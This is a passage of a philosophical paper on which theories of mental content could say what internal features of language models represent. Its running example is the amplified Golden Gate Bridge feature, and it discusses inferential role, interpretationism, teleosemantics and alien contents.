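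On an inferential account, the bridge feature's content would depend on what activates it and what conclusions it leads to. Mandelkern and Linzen think that language models should be able to acquire connections between words, including inferences, but argue that these connections are not enough for reference. People on two planets could draw the same inferences with the word "water" but use it for different substances. Similarly, if a duplicate planet had a duplicate bridge, with exactly the same books written about it, a model trained there could have an identical feature. The two features would have the same inferential role, but it would be odd to say that either feature was about both bridges.

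A defender could accept that role gives the feature only a general content, roughly that of a description which fits both bridges. That is a respectable kind of content, and it may be all that words such as "and" have. Error is a more serious problem. Suppose the model regularly passes from the bridge to Los Angeles. If the feature's content comes from all the transitions the model actually makes, this one helps to determine the content and cannot be a mistake. Calling it a mistake requires a standard for how the feature should behave. Other people's use of words or the history of training could supply that standard, but then the content would not come from role alone.

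It is also unclear how closely a feature's role could match that of a human concept. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that human language depends on formats of computation that are more than linear, whereas transformers support linear formats at best. He concludes that language models are models of their corpus, not of human capacities. If the difference is as deep as he thinks, a feature might match a human concept in many inferences without having the same role overall.

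In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on philosophers' accounts of scientific models to argue that a language model represents a class of appropriate text constructed by its makers, and does not directly represent the world. This need not settle what any particular feature represents. In the old tide-predicting machines, the wheels and pulleys together modelled the height of the water, while one wheel stood for the effect of the moon. However, the wheel stood for this because an engineer designed it to, and that explanation is not available for the bridge feature, which no engineer designed.

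### Interpretation and several theories at once

According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed in different ways, a system has certain beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. The theory therefore applies to a whole model or chatbot, and it gives a feature content only if we add that the feature helps to realise one of the system's beliefs.

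Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for such beliefs and desires suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs over many steps, make plans and revise them when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, and the agents often begin each session without memory of earlier ones. Small changes in a prompt can also produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might count as a separate agent, or that a stable aim such as pleasing the user might explain the differences.

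The amplified bridge feature is an awkward case for interpretationism. The altered Claude described itself as the bridge and also recommended driving across it. An interpreter could attribute to the model a belief that it was the bridge, a desire to talk about the bridge, or no coherent set of beliefs at all. Amplifying the feature changed the model's behaviour, but that change does not determine which interpretation is best.

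In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems through attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. One challenge he sets is to build a system that logs all of a model's relevant attitudes over time. The bridge feature could contribute to such a log, but it does not express a proposition. It may be active whether the model represents the bridge as open or as closed, so the log would also have to record which other states the feature combined with, and whether the model accepted the resulting proposition or merely considered it. Chalmers treats theories of content as one of the tools for this kind of interpretation, so his proposal does not replace them.

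Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that different theories place on internal representations. The conditions are that a state carries information about the world, affects the model's behaviour, supports patterns of reasoning like those of ordinary psychology, has a structure that mirrors that of what it represents, and was produced by a process of selection. If a state meets all five, the case for calling it a representation doesn't depend on which theory is correct.

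The case is weaker for any specific content, because a state could meet different conditions with respect to different things. The bridge feature might carry information about both the bridge and the text, mirror patterns of word use, and have been selected because it improved next-token prediction. It would then meet several conditions, but not all with respect to the same thing. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that exactly what models represent is still an open question.

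One of their examples shows how this can happen. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with a few examples that named its position. GPT-3 could then name positions that the examples had not covered. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the grids so that the direction words no longer had their ordinary meanings. This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned how the directions relate to each other. But because the same relations worked with the rotated grids, they do not by themselves make any state represent north. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise think that structural conditions in general need to be combined with others.

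They also mention Neander's theory, which few papers on language models discuss, and they count training as the kind of selection that teleological theories require. But they do not ask whether a model's activations are perceptual, so their argument supports the assumption that training gives functions but not the application of her theory to the bridge feature.

### A theory made for networks

All these theories were developed for people, animals or public language. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) tries to remove what is specific to humans from such theories. It describes its treatment of Saul Kripke's account of names as an attempt to "deanthropocentrize a bit, and see how far we could get". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) suggest that the best theory for artificial networks may turn out to be substantially different, though they say its form is far from clear.

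They do say that such a theory should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states have content, and help to predict what happens when researchers change those states. Interpretability research already does the last of these quite well. When researchers amplified the bridge feature, the model wrote about the bridge, as the feature's label had led them to expect. But they would have expected the same result if the feature represented words about the bridge, so a theory could predict the effects of many interventions without settling whether the feature represents the bridge or the words.

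Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether the content belongs to part of an AI system or to the whole. A current system may combine several language models with external memory, a search engine and programs that run code. If such a system looks up whether the bridge is open and changes a travel plan, the content "the bridge is closed" might belong to the base model, the planning module or the whole system. They suggest that different components might acquire content in different ways. A search tool that retrieves reports about the bridge could give the system an up-to-date connection to it, even if no feature in the language model had the function of tracking the bridge.

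Their most radical suggestion is that the contents of networks may not match human concepts at all. Even though people wrote the training text, a model might track whatever matters for prediction or reward, which could divide the world differently from the way people do. The feature in Gemma 2 2B that various labels connect with a landmark, teams, awards and retrievers may be a modest example. The uses of the word "Golden" may be a natural category for a system that predicts text, even though they look like a confused mixture of topics.

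Allowing alien contents makes error much harder to identify. When the bridge feature is weakly active on a passage about Alcatraz, a researcher may say that it misrepresents the passage. Someone who takes alien contents seriously can reply that it correctly represents a category for which people have no word. Without independent evidence about the feature's function, nothing rules out this reply, and the disjunction problem returns in a new form. Alien contents are still worth taking seriously, because it would be surprising if every feature corresponded neatly to a human concept. But a theory that allows them has a greater need for a way to determine when a feature is wrong.

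### One theory for early features and another for abstract ones?

Neander restricts her theory to perceptual states, which leaves room for a different theory of concepts. A similar division might suit a language model, with one theory for embeddings and character counts and another for the bridge feature. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues against looking for a single vehicle or format of representation in a network, since there may be several. That alone does not imply several theories of content, because one theory might explain how both words and sentences get their meanings, even though their formats differ.

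The difference between token embeddings and contextual activations is a better reason for a division. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares it to the long-standing question of how much of a word's meaning on a given occasion is fixed and how much comes from context. For "el" in "Eiffel", nearly everything about the tower has to come from context, whereas the embedding of a common whole word like "bridge" may contribute a good deal. On Mallory's account, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word generally appears. A feature in the middle layers responds to a particular passage, so it could be about what that passage discusses. The two kinds of state may therefore need different explanations, whether or not either is perceptual.

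However, depth in the network is not a reliable guide to where the division should fall. Pre-training optimizes all the layers for the same objective, and post-training usually adjusts both early and late layers. If functions come from this history, an early feature and a late one can differ only in what training preserved each for. A theory such as Shea's could cover both with the same principles, explaining one feature's content by a correlation and another's by a structural correspondence.

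The choice of theory also matters less for early features, because nearly all the candidates for their contents are facts about text. If CDAT applies, the count states in Claude 3.5 Haiku represent how many characters the line contains so far. On a consumer-based theory, they might instead represent how much room is left. Both contents concern the same line of text, and an experiment on line-breaking could help to choose between them. The choice of theory matters more for the bridge feature, because the theories differ on whether its content is a fact about text at all.
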